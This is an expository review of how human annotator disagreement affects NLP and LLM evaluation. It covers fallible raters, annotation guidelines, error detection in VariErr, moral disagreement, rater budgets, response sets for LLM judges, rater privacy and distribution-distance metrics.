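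Resnick and colleagues conclude that no method is theoretically justified for tasks that have objectivity and equanimity but no way to check the answers. Even a perfect model will score below 100% against any finite panel of raters who sometimes make mistakes. In one of their simulations, raters recognise 80% of positive items and 70% of negative ones. A model that is right 99% of the time then agrees with a single rater on only 74% of items, and with the majority of five raters on 88%.

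A larger panel of raters doesn't guarantee that models will be ranked correctly either. In another constructed case, one model is right 74% of the time and its rival 64%. Researchers who score both models against a single rater's labels would rank them correctly, but those who use the majority vote of three raters would put the worse model ahead. Both margins are less than 0.2 percentage points, so the result is more a warning than a description of what usually happens.

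More seriously, a model can make the same mistakes as the raters. Suppose that 10% of the labels are wrong. A perfect model would match the other 90%. A model that copied every wrong label and made mistakes on another 10% of items would also match 90%, although its true accuracy would be only 80%. Knowing how often raters err doesn't help to tell these models apart, because they differ in whether they err on the same items as the raters. Models trained on human labels seem especially likely to repeat raters' mistakes.

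Resnick and colleagues think that such tasks are uncommon, since a question whose answer nobody can check usually has no correct answer. Moral questions may be an important exception.

### Guidelines that impose a reading or invite one

The people who write the guidelines for a labelling task can partly decide whether it has correct answers. Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2021) distinguish two approaches in *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks*. In the prescriptive approach, raters apply a single view set out in the guidelines, whatever they think themselves. In the descriptive approach, they give their own view, as they would in a survey.

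To see how much this matters, they randomly split 60 raters into three groups of 20 and had each group label the same 200 Twitter posts.

| Question | Guidance | Average agreement | Fleiss' kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Do you personally feel this post is hateful?" | None | 74% | 0.20 |
| "Does this post meet the criteria for hate speech?" | Detailed guidelines | 94% | 0.78 |
| "Does this post meet the criteria for hate speech?" | Short definition | 73% | 0.15 |

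Detailed guidelines greatly increased agreement among raters, as measured by Fleiss' kappa, a measure of agreement for more than two raters. A short definition had no such effect. Raters given the short definition also disagreed about much the same posts as those who gave their personal view, which suggests that they fell back on their own opinions. A dataset labelled using only a short definition would look prescriptive, but its labels would mostly be opinions.

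Under prescriptive guidelines, a disagreement means that a rater misapplied the rules or that the rules are unclear, and the dataset's makers can correct the label or rewrite the rule. Under descriptive guidelines, a disagreement may be a slip or a sincere difference, and no one can tell which from the labels alone, so low agreement is weak evidence about the quality of the work. But prescriptive guidelines take expertise to write and time to learn, and they never cover every case. Somebody must also choose which view the guidelines impose, possibly without consulting the people it affects.

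Aroyo and Welty complain that precise guidelines force raters into choices they may not believe. This complaint is therefore fair only for some datasets. A platform that wants to know whether a model follows its hate speech policy needs labels that follow the policy, and raters' private beliefs don't matter for that purpose. The complaint is justified when researchers present those labels as what "humans" think. A model that matches the second group in the experiment has shown that it can apply a rulebook, but researchers would need the first group's labels to find out whether it agrees with people about hatefulness.

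### Finding the mistakes in a set of labels

Averaging over raters treats every label as what the rater really thinks. Resnick and colleagues acknowledge that stray clicks and careless reading would distort the result. Researchers who want people's own judgments therefore need a way to find these mistakes.

One approach is to collect enough ratings of each item for patterns to become visible. In *Inherent Disagreements in Human Textual Inferences* (2019), Pavlick and Kwiatkowski showed each of about 500 sentence pairs to 50 online workers, who used a slider to rate how likely the second sentence was to be true if the first was. After removing unreliable workers and unusable ratings, they had 496 pairs with an average of 39 ratings each.

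They reasoned that if a pair has one true answer and raters merely miss it by varying amounts, the ratings should form a single bell curve around that answer. For each pair, they set aside ten ratings and fitted two models to the rest, one with a single curve and one that could use several. A second peak that came from chance should not help predict the ten unseen ratings, but the more flexible model usually predicted them as well as the single curve did, or better. About 20% of pairs had a substantial second peak, and few had more than two peaks. In one of these pairs, raters disagreed about whether swatting something is necessarily forceful.

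More context didn't reduce disagreement in a smaller test, which Pavlick and Kwiatkowski call exploratory. Raters saw two single words, two sentences, or a paragraph followed by a sentence. The variance of their ratings was 0.34 with words, 0.41 with sentences, and 0.56 with paragraphs. Tiredness might explain some of that increase, but it should spread ratings out rather than gather them into two peaks. The evidence for separate peaks was also stronger with sentences and paragraphs than with single words.

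Their method shows that a disagreement is repeatable, but not that it is legitimate. If a third of raters misunderstood the same word, their ratings would form a stable second peak too. The method also does not identify which individual labels are slips.

*VariErr NLI* (Weber-Genzel, Peng and colleagues, 2024) went back to the raters to tell mistakes from legitimate disagreement. The four raters, who were Master's students in computational linguistics and the paper's first author, first labelled 500 sentence pairs by whether the second sentence followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither. They could choose more than one label and wrote a sentence to explain each choice, which produced 1,933 explanations. At least a month later, all four reviewed all the explanations, including their own, and judged whether each made sense for its label, without knowing who had written it. This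 gave 7,732 judgments.

A label counts as an error if none of the raters who gave it stood by any of their explanations for it. One item was about the Jesuits' failure to convert people in Asia. A rater marked the second sentence as following from the first, explaining that both "suggest that the speaker does not understand". The item contains no such speaker, and all four raters rejected the explanation, including the one who wrote it.

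Other cases are less clear. In one, raters read that a newspaper insert might cost as little as 5 or 6 cents, and judged the statement that inserts can cost as much as $5. Two raters answered that the text didn't settle the matter. A third called the statement a contradiction because the text says cents, not dollars. In the second round, that rater rejected this explanation, while two of the others accepted it. The label is therefore an error by the rule above, though it would have counted as valid if the other raters' judgment had been decisive.

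| Labels kept | Explanations | Different labels per item | Krippendorff's alpha |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 1,933 | 1.76 | 0.35 |
| Those whose own author accepted them | 1,712 | 1.50 | 0.50 |
| Those that at least two of the other three raters accepted | 1,601 | 1.28 | 0.69 |

The raters withdrew 221 explanations, and 188 of the 500 items had at least one such problem. Mistakes were common, but items still had an average of 1.5 labels without them. These rates probably don't apply to language inference in general, because Weber-Genzel and colleagues drew their items from a collection chosen for low agreement.

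They also tested whether unpopular labels tend to be mistakes, using an earlier project that had asked 100 online workers about each item. Of the 100 labels with the least support among those workers, 35 were errors, compared with about 15 in a random 100. Rarity is therefore a useful clue, but deleting those labels would have removed 65 that a rater stood by along with the 35 mistakes. The other three raters' judgments were a better guide, with 47 errors among the 100 labels they accepted least. When GPT-4 used the explanations to rank labels by how likely they were to be mistakes, 46 of its top 100 were errors.

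Whether to remove errors depends on the claim being tested. *LeWiDi-2025 at NLPerspectives* (Leonardelli, Casola and colleagues, 2025) describes a competition on predicting disagreement that used only first-round labels. Raters later withdrew about 15% of the distinct labels, but competitors were still rewarded for predicting them. This is reasonable if the aim is to predict what people will do, since people make mistakes, but it is a poor test of whether a model understands the range of defensible readings.

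### Is the disagreement in the items or in the people?

Chew and colleagues fitted their statistical model to inference data from VariErr. They also used VariErr's second round to study why one rater accepts another's explanation. If some items confuse everyone, differences between items should explain most of the variation in acceptance, and it makes sense to look for one correct answer. If people hold stable, differing views, more of the variation should come from the raters and from particular pairs of raters who regularly accept or reject each other's reasoning.

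The variance was 1.16 between judges, 0.94 between items, 0.23 between particular pairs of judge and writer, and 0.02 between the people who wrote the explanations. Chew and colleagues conclude that the task fits individual truths better than a single shared one, but the figures support this only weakly. The large variance between judges may just mean that some were stricter than others, which is compatible with one correct answer. The variance between pairs is better evidence of shared readings, but it is small and comes from 16 pairs. In four of those pairs the judge rated their own explanations, so some of the variance may reflect people's preference for their own reasoning.

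Chew and colleagues also report a more persuasive result. On ambiguous items, raters had about nine times the odds of departing from the consensus, but about a third lower odds of later rejecting their own answer, than on other items. People who gave unusual answers to ambiguous items generally meant them. The ninefold figure is partly a product of the method, because the researchers used the labels to identify ambiguous items, but the lower odds of self-rejection are harder to attribute to the method.

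The four VariErr raters had stable habits that random noise would not produce. In *Human Label Variation as Stable Signal*, Chen, Hong and colleagues (2026) trained a program to identify which rater had given a label and explanation. It was right 57% of the time from a single answer, compared with 25% for guessing, and 96% of the time from an average of 50 answers. But the program could use writing habits, such as longer explanations or more frequent use of "may", as well as differences in judgment. Chew and colleagues also caution against reading too much into stable patterns in their own results, since two raters may agree regularly because they learned the same bad shortcut, or because they are experts and the others are not.

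### Moral questions

Most people accept that a careful reader can determine what a sentence about newspaper prices says, but philosophers disagree about whether questions like "Is eating meat wrong?" have correct answers. Their main positions imply different ways of scoring a model.

Sayre-McCord's *Realism, Moral* (2013) defines moral realism as the view that moral judgments are factual claims and that some of them are true. On this view, if two people disagree about whether eating meat is wrong, at least one of them is mistaken. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Disagreement* (2021), realists explain why such mistakes are so common by pointing to bias, self-interest, too little reflection, and disagreements about ordinary facts. People may differ over the death penalty, for example, because they have different beliefs about its effects. Some disagreements may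 be only apparent, since two societies could accept the same basic principles but judge polygamy differently because their circumstances differ.

A realist should want to score a model against the moral facts, but nobody has a list of the correct answers. If all moral errors are equally bad, this is the case for which Resnick and colleagues found no justified method. If some are worse than others, they recommend scoring against individual raters, which a realist has good reason to reject. In a society where most people approved of slavery, a model that condemned it would get a low score even though it was right. Realists can still prefer some labels to others, such as those from raters who know the relevant facts, have nothing to gain from the answer and have taken time to think. Such labels are evidence of the correct answer, and a model could be more accurate than the raters who supplied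 them.

Moral realists also need only hold that some moral truths are objective, as Enoch points out in *How Is Moral Disagreement a Problem for Realism*. A realist could therefore score a model's answers about torture against a single correct answer, and score its answers about how much to spend on a friend's wedding present against the spread of human opinion.

Relativists hold that whether a moral claim is true depends on somebody's standards, often those of a culture or social group. Two people from different groups can then disagree without either being mistaken, though people can still make mistakes by misapplying their own group's standards. On this view, a model should be scored separately against each group, because an average across groups doesn't represent standards that anyone holds. The simplest version, subjectivism, treats a moral claim as a report of the speaker's own attitude,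 which leads to scoring against each rater separately. Critics object that subjectivism makes moral disputes merely apparent, since a person who disapproves of eating meat and a person who doesn't could both be describing their own attitudes correctly.

Constructivists accept that there are moral truths but think they depend on a process of reasoning or agreement. In one common version, an act is wrong if it breaks rules that people would accept after fair and informed discussion. A model's answers should then be compared with the conclusions people reach through this process, rather than with their first reactions. *Notes to Moral Disagreement* (Tersman, 2026) reports that some philosophers think constructivism can better account for moral knowledge, though others dispute this. Constructivism is also practical for scoring, because researchers can at least try to imitate the process by giving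 raters the facts and having them discuss the question. The outcome will depend on who takes part and what counts as fair.

Suppose 100 raters, 50 from each of two communities, judge whether eating meat is permissible. 45 raters in community A say yes, and 15 in community B do. After learning more about farming and discussing the question together, 80 of the 100 say no. A model answers "permissible".

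| Reading of moral disagreement | What the model's answer should match | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Realist | The moral fact | Right or wrong, but the votes don't show which |
| Relativist, group standards | Each community's standards | Probably right for A and wrong for B |
| Subjectivist | Each rater's own attitude | 60% |
| Constructivist | The outcome of informed discussion | Probably wrong |

The usual method, a majority vote of the original labels, would mark the model as correct. A realist could defend this method only by assuming that most people are right about this question and that their errors are largely independent.

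Evidence about disagreement isn't yet enough to decide between these positions. Much of the philosophical debate is about whether moral disagreements would survive if everybody were fully informed, unbiased and reflective. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a possible example: people in the American South are more accepting of violent responses to insults than people in the North. Some philosophers doubt that ignorance of facts could explain this difference, but they offer the example tentatively because the people involved may not have examined their views systematically. The encyclopedia suggests that it's too early to estimate confidently how much disagreement would survive, partly because philosophers don't agree on what counts as a shortcoming in how people form moral views.

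Moral realists and relativists can accept the same record of what people say about eating meat, so a researcher can claim that a model answers as people do without choosing between the two views. Anyone who claims that the model gives good moral answers has to choose. A single accuracy figure on a moral test then depends on a view about morality, and the test's makers should say which one.

### Can a rater be wrong?

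One objection to keeping all the labels is that no rater could then be wrong. A careless or confused rater would count as much as a thoughtful one, and people could defend almost any answer from a model by finding a rater who gave the same one.

A project can keep every rater's answer and still mark some as errors. Scoring against individual raters also gives a model little credit for an eccentric answer. If 3% of people share that answer, the model scores 3% on the item.

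VariErr offers a stronger reply, because it shows that raters can be wrong by their own standards. The rater who found a confused speaker in a sentence about Jesuits later rejected that reading themselves, so no majority had to overrule them. But self-rejection is an imperfect test of error. Raters saw the others' explanations in the second round, so some may have changed their minds because they felt outnumbered. Others may have stood by their misreadings, since a person can misread a text the same way twice.

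Letting the other raters decide catches more errors, but it also lets the majority dismiss unusual views again. This matters most for "neutral" labels. Of the 153 explanations for "neutral" that the author, the other raters, or both rejected, the author still accepted 92. Some of those 92 were surely wrong, but the votes alone don't show which. The safest explanations to discard are those that both the author and the other raters reject. For the rest, somebody has to read the explanation and compare it with the text.

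Reading raters' explanations reveals mistakes that have nothing to do with perspective. A rater who calls a post hateful because they mistook its target for someone else has made a factual error, even if the judgment is sincere. A rater working under prescriptive guidelines can also misunderstand the rules. Relativists and realists can both accept these corrections, because a person who misreads a post has also misapplied their own standards.

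The hardest case is a rater who reads the post correctly, knows the facts, has reflected on the question and still gives an answer that most people find appalling. Data cleaning can't show that this rater is mistaken. A moral realist may say that the rater is mistaken, but has to defend that claim with a moral argument. Researchers who exclude the answer are deciding whose judgments should count, and they should report this as part of their choice of reference population, separately from their count of labelling errors.

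## Collecting the judgments: how many raters and what to ask them

Even with the right reference population, researchers can get a wrong label by chance because they ask only a few of its members about each item. If 60% of a population would call a comment offensive, the majority of five randomly chosen members will call it inoffensive about 32% of the time.

| Raters | Chance that the majority says "not offensive" | Standard error of the estimated share |
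|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 0.49 |
| 5 | 32% | 0.22 |
| 25 | 15% | 0.10 |
| 101 | 2% | 0.05 |

The standard error is the typical gap between the share of raters who say "offensive" and the share of the population who would. For a true share p and K raters, it is √(p(1 − p) / K), so halving it takes four times as many raters. With five raters and a population split nearly evenly, the typical gap is 22 percentage points, so a three-to-two vote is very weak evidence of what most people think.

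Wrong majorities are mostly a problem for items that divide people. If 90% of people would call a comment offensive, the majority of a five-person panel gets it wrong less than 1% of the time. The formula assumes a random sample, so it leaves out any error from an unrepresentative rater pool.

### More items or more raters per item

A budget of 1,000 ratings could pay for one rating on each of 1,000 items, or for 100 ratings on each of ten. If the aim is to estimate a model's average score, the first plan is better. With N items and K different raters on each, the variance of the average is

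(variance between items + variance between raters on the same item / K) / N

Suppose a model agrees with 70% of people on average, with a standard deviation of 20 points between items. The variance is then 0.04 between items and 0.17 between raters of the same item. The standard error of the model's score is 1.4 points with 1,000 items and one rater each, 2.4 points with 100 items and ten raters each, and 6.5 points with ten items and 100 raters each. Any extra rating reduces the chance error from raters, but only ratings of new items also reduce the chance error from the choice of items.

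Riley, Deutsch and colleagues (2024), in *Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability*, reached the same conclusion for rankings of machine translation systems. Professional translators marked errors in the output of 15 English–German and 13 English–Chinese systems. Three translators rated each document, which produced nearly 140,000 ratings of short passages. The researchers simulated smaller studies by drawing subsets of these ratings, and measured how often a repeat study preserved the order of every pair of systems that the first study had found significantly different. For the same number of ratings, rating each document once gave more stable rankings than rating half as many documents twice.

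The translators' agreement helps explain this result. On a single document, two translators' rankings of the systems had an average correlation of only 0.40 for German and 0.29 for Chinese. Over all the documents that both rated, much of the disagreement about particular documents averaged out, and the correlations were 0.69 and 0.85.

For German, rankings were about twice as stable when the same translator rated every system's version of a document as when the simulation assigned translations without restriction. A harsh translator who rates every version lowers all the systems' scores, rather than only the scores of the systems they happen to be assigned.

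Riley and colleagues had at most three ratings per document, so they couldn't test whether ten or a hundred would help. They studied only rankings, and they warn that the advice may not apply to untrained raters.

### Measuring the spread of opinion

Adding items helps much less when researchers want to know how people's answers to each item are spread. Suppose 60% of people would say "yes" to each item in a test, and one model correctly predicts 60% while another predicts 100%. A common measure is mean absolute error, the distance between the predicted share and the share among the raters, averaged over items.

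| Raters per item | Average error of the model that predicts 60% | Average error of the model that predicts 100% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.48 | 0.40 |
| 5 | 0.17 | 0.40 |
| 100 | 0.04 | 0.40 |

With one rater, the observed share is always 0% or 100%. The correct model is therefore off by 60 or 40 points on every item, while the overconfident model is exactly right on 60% of items. Adding items would only make researchers more certain of the wrong ranking. Some other scores avoid this problem, including the negative log-likelihood used for Centaur, on which the correct prediction scores better on average even with a single rating per item.

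Homan, Korn and colleagues (2024), in *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?*, studied the trade-off by simulation because no public dataset has enough ratings to study it directly. They fitted statistical distributions to real ratings and used them to generate as many simulated items and raters as they needed. In each run, model A's answers came from the same distribution as the simulated people's, and model B's came from a slightly distorted one, so model A was better by design. The researchers then measured how many ratings a test needed to detect the difference. They counted a difference as detected if two equally good models would show one at least that large less than 5% of the time.

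For many measures, five to ten ratings per item were too few. With mean absolute error, even a test of 1,000 items needed at least 25 raters per item, or 25,000 ratings. For a fixed budget, using as many as 100 raters per item on fewer items could make the test more sensitive. The exception was a measure that counts "wins", the items on which model A comes closer than model B to the average human rating. If A's error on an item is 0.10 and B's is 0.12, new ratings that move A's error to 0.11 don't change the winner. Extra raters therefore add little to this measure, and the budget is better spent on more items.

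In *Forest vs Tree*, Pandita, Korn and colleagues (2025) extended the simulations to tasks where raters choose between categories. They tried budgets from 100 to 50,000 ratings on distributions fitted to five datasets. For every dataset, 1,000 ratings or fewer were enough on at least one measure, almost always with more than ten raters per item. This figure is not directly comparable with the 25,000 above, because it comes from the most favourable measure on each dataset and the two teams distorted model B in different ways.

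In *Building better AI benchmarks*, two of the researchers, Korn and Welty (2026), turn these results into a rule of thumb. They recommend more items for checking whether a model matches the majority vote, and more raters per item for capturing the range of opinion. The second recommendation explains most of the apparent conflict with the translation study. Riley and colleagues wanted to know which system was better overall, so they could treat disagreement about one document as noise. A study of human label variation measures that disagreement, which requires several people's answers to the same item.

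### When one person rates many items

The simulations above treat every rating as if it came from a new person. In most datasets each rater judges many items, so this assumption can cause a large error.

Suppose ten people each judge 100 comments and call half of them offensive on average. If the 1,000 ratings came from 1,000 different people, the standard error of that average would be 1.6 points, leaving aside differences between the comments. But some people are stricter than others. If their personal rates vary with a standard deviation of 10 points, the choice of these ten people alone contributes an error of 10 / √10 = 3.2 points, and the total is about 3.5. Asking each of them about another thousand comments wouldn't bring the error below 3.2, because there would still be only ten people. Testing two models against the same raters cancels part of this error, but usually not all.

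Pandita and colleagues (2026) accounted for repeated ratings with a multi-level bootstrap. A bootstrap estimates how much a result depends on chance by repeatedly drawing new samples from the data with replacement, so the same item or person can appear more than once. Their version draws a set of items, then a set of raters, and keeps each chosen rater's answers to all the chosen items. A very lenient rater in the sample therefore affects the results for every item, as in a real study. For comparison, the researchers also drew new raters separately for each item, so that one rater's leniency no longer carried across all the items.

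They applied both methods to DICES, the chatbot safety dataset in which every rater judged every conversation. They took model A's answers from the human ratings and produced model B's by changing a fraction of those answers at random. Accuracy here means agreement with the raters' most common answer.

| Answers changed | Raters kept across items? | Labels needed for accuracy | Labels needed for mean absolute error |
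|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | Yes | 5,000 (40 raters per item) | 1,000 (100 per item) |
| 30% | No | 5,000 (40 per item) | 1,000 (40 per item) |
| 20% | Yes | More than 50,000 | 2,500 (100 per item) |
| 20% | No | 25,000 (20 per item) | 1,000 (80 per item) |

Breaking up the raters' habits made the results look too certain. For accuracy with 5,000 labels and 30% of answers changed, the p-value, which estimates how often chance alone would produce such a difference, was 0.019 instead of 0.045. With 20% changed, a researcher who ignored these habits would conclude that 25,000 labels were enough, when even 50,000 were not. The effect was larger in a dataset of toxic comments that raters had labeled in batches of 20. The number of labels needed for accuracy rose from 500 to 2,500 once the simulation accounted for the batches.

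With 100 raters per conversation, 1,000 labels cover only ten conversations. That was enough to detect model B because its faults were spread at random over every conversation. Real models often fail on particular kinds of input. If a model handles 5% of conversations badly, a random set of ten will include none of them about 60% of the time. Researchers should therefore consider ten conversations enough to detect a general fault, but use many more to find rare ones.

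The DICES results also complicate Korn and Welty's advice to favour more items over more raters per item when measuring accuracy, since the successful test with the fewest total ratings used 40 raters per item. On the toxic comments, one rating per item was best for accuracy, but this may be because the dataset has only five raters per comment. A simulation that draws 100 ratings for a comment therefore keeps repeating the same five people's answers. When the researchers cut DICES to five raters, its results began to resemble those for the toxic comments.

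No single number of raters suits every project, so a sensible plan is to choose the measure first, collect many ratings on a small pilot set, and then use a simulation to divide the remaining budget. The pilot should include enough different raters, or the simulation will have the same problem as the one on toxic comments.

### One answer or every acceptable answer

Most rating tasks use forced choice, in which each rater has to pick one answer. A rater who thinks "yes" and "no" are both reasonable still has to choose, and the dataset doesn't record that they would have accepted the other answer. Researchers can instead ask raters to mark every answer they consider reasonable. The answers a rater marks are called their response set.

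The two formats can give very different pictures of the same people. Suppose that two groups judge whether a chatbot's reply is rude:

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Accept only "rude" | 20% | 20% |
| Accept only "not rude" | 20% | 20% |
| Accept both | 60% | 60% |
| Of those who accept both, pick "rude" if forced | 80% | 20% |
| **Forced choice: pick "rude"** | **68%** | **32%** |
| **Response set: accept "rude"** | **80%** | **80%** |
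| **Response set: accept "not rude"** | **80%** | **80%** |

The groups hold the same views about the reply, but their majority labels are opposite because they differ only in what they do when in doubt. People in group A might label a doubtful reply "rude", while people in group B might label it "not rude". A model that answers "not rude" agrees with B's label and contradicts A's, although 80% of each group would accept its answer.

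Two groups can also make the same forced choices but differ in which answers they accept. In a third group, 68% might accept only "rude" and 32% only "not rude". Its forced choices would be identical to group A's, but 68% of its members would find a model's answer of "not rude" unacceptable, compared with 20% of group A.

Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025), in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy*, examined how this affects the choice of an LLM judge. The usual method is to collect forced choices from people and select the model that best matches those choices. Across 11 rating tasks and nine commercial models, judges selected this way performed as much as 31% worse than those selected with response sets.

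Guerdan and colleagues found that Claude 3.5 Sonnet matched people's forced choices best on a toxicity task, while Mistral Small came second to last. Mistral Small became the best judge when they used response sets instead. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was also about 30% less consistent than Mistral Small with human decisions about what to filter. Both models are now old, but a newer judge could be misranked in the same way, because the information is lost when people answer the question.

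They also prove that forced choices cannot reveal the response sets unless the task tells raters what to do when several answers fit. Even unlimited ratings wouldn't help, because many combinations of response sets produce the same forced choices.

The 31% figure is less solid than the proof. It is the largest loss the researchers found, and it depends on an assumption. The datasets contained only forced choices from human raters, so the researchers had to assume what share of the raters who picked the negative answer would also have accepted the positive one. They tried a range of values based on the behaviour of LLMs, which varied widely. For fluency ratings, the estimates ran from 0.10 to 0.53. When the assumed share was below about 0.2 to 0.3, the best forced-choice measure selected judges almost as good as those selected with response sets.

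Small changes in this assumption can still matter a great deal for other purposes. In one analysis of toxicity, researchers counted an output as toxic if at least half of people would accept that label. When they assumed that 5% of those who answered "not toxic" would also have accepted "toxic", the estimated share of toxic outputs doubled.

The VariErr project asked four raters to label sentence pairs, explain their labels, and later review them. Raters could give a pair several labels, but on average each wrote slightly less than one explanation per pair. When they later read each other's explanations, they accepted some labels they had not given themselves. Permitting several answers may therefore not be enough to collect every label a rater would accept, and the instructions should probably ask raters to consider each answer separately.

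For a yes-or-no question, the simplest remedy is to add a "maybe" option and instruct raters to choose it when both answers are reasonable. Without that instruction, raters might use "maybe" to mean "I don't know". Where a "maybe" option isn't practical, Guerdan and colleagues recommend collecting response sets, in which raters select every answer they consider reasonable. A project that already has forced choices can collect both formats on a small sample and use it to estimate how raters choose when they find more than one answer reasonable. In experiments by Guerdan and colleagues, a sample of 100 worked almost as well as complete information.

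Response sets take more thought from raters and may therefore cost more, but they let whoever uses the data decide how to treat doubtful cases. A children's website might remove any comment that many people think could reasonably be called toxic, while a political forum might remove only those that are hard to defend as "not toxic". With forced choices, each rater has already made that decision in their own way, probably without knowing it.

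### What to record

To follow raters across items, researchers need an identifier that stays with each person throughout the dataset. Pandita and colleagues report that public benchmarks often leave it out. Five labels per item show how far people disagreed, but without identifiers nobody can tell whether one strict rater cast the dissenting vote every time. The record should also show which items each person saw and in which batch.

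People who reuse the data need the exact question, the guidelines and the permitted answers, since a split between "yes" and "no" means something different if raters could also choose "maybe". They also need the raters' backgrounds to compare the rater pool with a reference population or to reweight the answers. When raters judge offensive language, a few questions about their attitudes may be more useful than a question about another demographic trait.

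Knowing how raters were recruited and paid helps readers judge how much care they are likely to have taken. Riley and colleagues report that their raters were professional translators who did this kind of work regularly and earned market wages. *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?* (2026) used people recruited through the website Prolific to rate the toxicity and sentiment of sentences, for an average of £9.95 an hour. The paper also states that participants gave informed consent, could withdraw at any time, and had their answers stored anonymously. Both projects collected human ratings, but a reader who knows these details would expect the two groups to have different skills and make different kinds of mistakes.

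Detailed records can make raters identifiable even without their names. D3code, another dataset in the simulations, has 4,309 raters from 21 countries, or about 205 per country. Dividing each country's raters by two genders and three age bands leaves an average of about 34 people per group. If such a dataset also recorded five levels of education and four religions, the average group would have fewer than two members. Anyone who knew that a colleague had taken part could look for the matching row and read all of that person's judgments. Judgments of comments about religion or politics could reveal a lot about the person's own beliefs.

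Projects can reduce this risk by giving each rater a new random identifier in each dataset, so that outsiders can't link a person's answers across projects. Broader age bands and fewer traits also help, though they limit how well later researchers can reweight the answers. The multi-level bootstrap needs identifiers but no background information, so a project could publish the labels with random identifiers and share the raters' backgrounds only with researchers who agree to protect them. The project should explain this to raters before they consent, because it can't recall copies of the data after publication.

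## Scoring a model against the spread of human answers

A project that has kept its individual labels can compare a model with the full spread of people's answers rather than only the most popular one. This requires enough labels per item to show the spread, a score for the difference between two distributions, and a way to get a distribution from the model.

### Datasets with many labels per item

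CIFAR-10 is a standard collection of photographs in ten categories, such as bird, cat and truck. Peterson, Battleday and colleagues (2019), in *Human uncertainty makes classification more robust*, had 2,571 online workers label its 10,000 test images again. Each worker sorted 200 images, which produced 511,400 labels, or about 51 per image. The resulting dataset, CIFAR-10H, records the share of people who chose each category for each image. The images are only 32 pixels wide, which suited the team because people rarely disagree about sharp photographs.

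Disagreement in CIFAR-10H therefore mostly reflects what people can make out. A blurry animal is either a cat or a dog, and some raters are wrong about it. Their answers are still useful for training, because they show which mistakes are reasonable. Peterson and colleagues trained eight kinds of image classifier, once on single labels and once on soft labels. Soft labels raised average accuracy from 83.5% to 84.5% on other CIFAR-10 images, and from 49.4% to 51.4% on a harder set in which, for example, zebras counted as horses. Soft labels also made the classifiers far less confident in their wrong answers. *An Assessment of Human vs. Model Uncertainty in Soft-Label Learning and Calibration* (2026) reports a larger benefit for ambiguous images than for MNIST, a collection of mostly clear handwritten digits.

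Several of the language datasets use natural language inference, the task of judging whether a context makes a statement definitely correct (entailment), definitely incorrect (contradiction) or neither (neutral). In *What Can We Learn from Collective Human Opinions on Natural Language Inference*, Nie, Zhou and Bansal (2020) built ChaosNLI by collecting 100 labels for each of 4,645 items. They chose 3,113 inference items on which only three of the original five raters had agreed. In the other 1,532 items, raters choose which of two events better explains how a short story gets from its beginning to its end.

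The 100 new labels per item changed the majority answer for 25% of items in one inference collection and 32% in the other. In one item, the context describes a woman sitting on a bench wearing headphones, and the statement is that she is listening to music. Three of the original five raters chose "entailment", but 93 of the 100 new raters chose "neutral", so the original majority was an accident of sampling. On another item, about whether a person gliding with a parachute is falling to safety, the new raters split 50 to 50, which confirmed that people were really divided.

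To catch careless workers, Nie and colleagues mixed in easy items on which more than 95% of people had given the same answer, and blocked anyone who got fewer than 75% of these right. They couldn't use low agreement to identify careless workers because the dataset is about disagreement.

The 2025 edition of LeWiDi, the competition on predicting disagreement, used four datasets that are much thinner per item:

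| Dataset | What raters judged | Permitted answers | Items | Labels | Raters |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conversational Sarcasm Corpus | How sarcastic a reply is | 1 to 6 | 7,036 | 31,984 | 872 |
| MultiPICo | Whether a reply is ironic, in nine languages | Yes or no | 18,778 | 94,342 | 506 |
| Paraphrase | Whether two questions mean the same | −5 to 5 | 500 | 2,000 | 4 |
| VariErr, first round | Natural language inference | One or more of three labels | 500 | 1,933 | 4 |

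The first two have hundreds of raters but only about five labels per item. In the last two, the same four people labelled every item and explained their answers. They sometimes disagreed sharply. Their paraphrase ratings for "Have you seen an alien craft?" and "Have you ever seen an alien?" were −3, −1, 4 and 5, so the average of 1.25 would not represent any of their answers.

### Measuring the distance between two distributions

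Suppose people split 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 among three answers to an item. Model A predicts 1, 0 and 0, and model B predicts 0.55, 0.35 and 0.10. Both models give the majority answer the highest probability, so an ordinary accuracy test gives them the same score.

The simplest alternative is the Manhattan distance, which adds up the gaps between the two distributions:

Manhattan distance = Σ |pₖ − qₖ|

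Here pₖ is the share of people who gave answer k, and qₖ is the share the model predicts. The distance is 0.4 + 0.3 + 0.1 = 0.8 for model A and 0.05 + 0.05 + 0 = 0.1 for model B. The distance ranges from 0 to 2, and it reaches 2 when the distributions have no answer in common.

The Jensen–Shannon distance compares each distribution with m, the average of the two. It uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence, KL(p‖q) = Σ pₖ log(pₖ / qₖ), which measures how badly q serves as a description of p:

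Jensen–Shannon distance = √(½ KL(p‖m) + ½ KL(q‖m))

The Jensen–Shannon distance runs from 0 to 1 with base-2 logarithms. Some researchers leave out the square root and report the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which makes the same gap look smaller. Model A, for example, has a distance of 0.49 but a divergence of 0.24.

Cross-entropy is −Σ pₖ log(qₖ). When each item has a single label, it reduces to the negative log-likelihood that the Centaur team used.

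| | Matches the majority? | Manhattan distance | Jensen–Shannon distance | Cross-entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | Yes | 0.80 | 0.49 | Infinite |
| Model B | Yes | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.904 |
| An exact prediction | Yes | 0 | 0 | 0.898 |

Earlier editions of LeWiDi ranked systems by cross-entropy. Leonardelli and colleagues explain that the organisers dropped it in 2025 because Rizzi and colleagues had shown in 2024 that it has several counterintuitive properties. For yes-or-no labels, Rizzi and colleagues found Manhattan and Euclidean distance more suitable, though they also saw problems with comparing items that have more than two possible answers.

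In the table, an exact prediction has a cross-entropy of 0.898 rather than 0, because the score includes the raters' own disagreement. If everyone had chosen the first answer, a model that gave it only 80% would score 0.22. A perfect prediction for a divided item therefore looks worse than a mediocre one for an item everyone agrees on. Model A scores infinity because it gave zero probability to an answer that somebody chose. A model that put all its probability on the least popular answer would also score infinity, although it is clearly worse. Software usually replaces the zero with a tiny number, and the average over a test can then depend heavily on which number the programmer picked.

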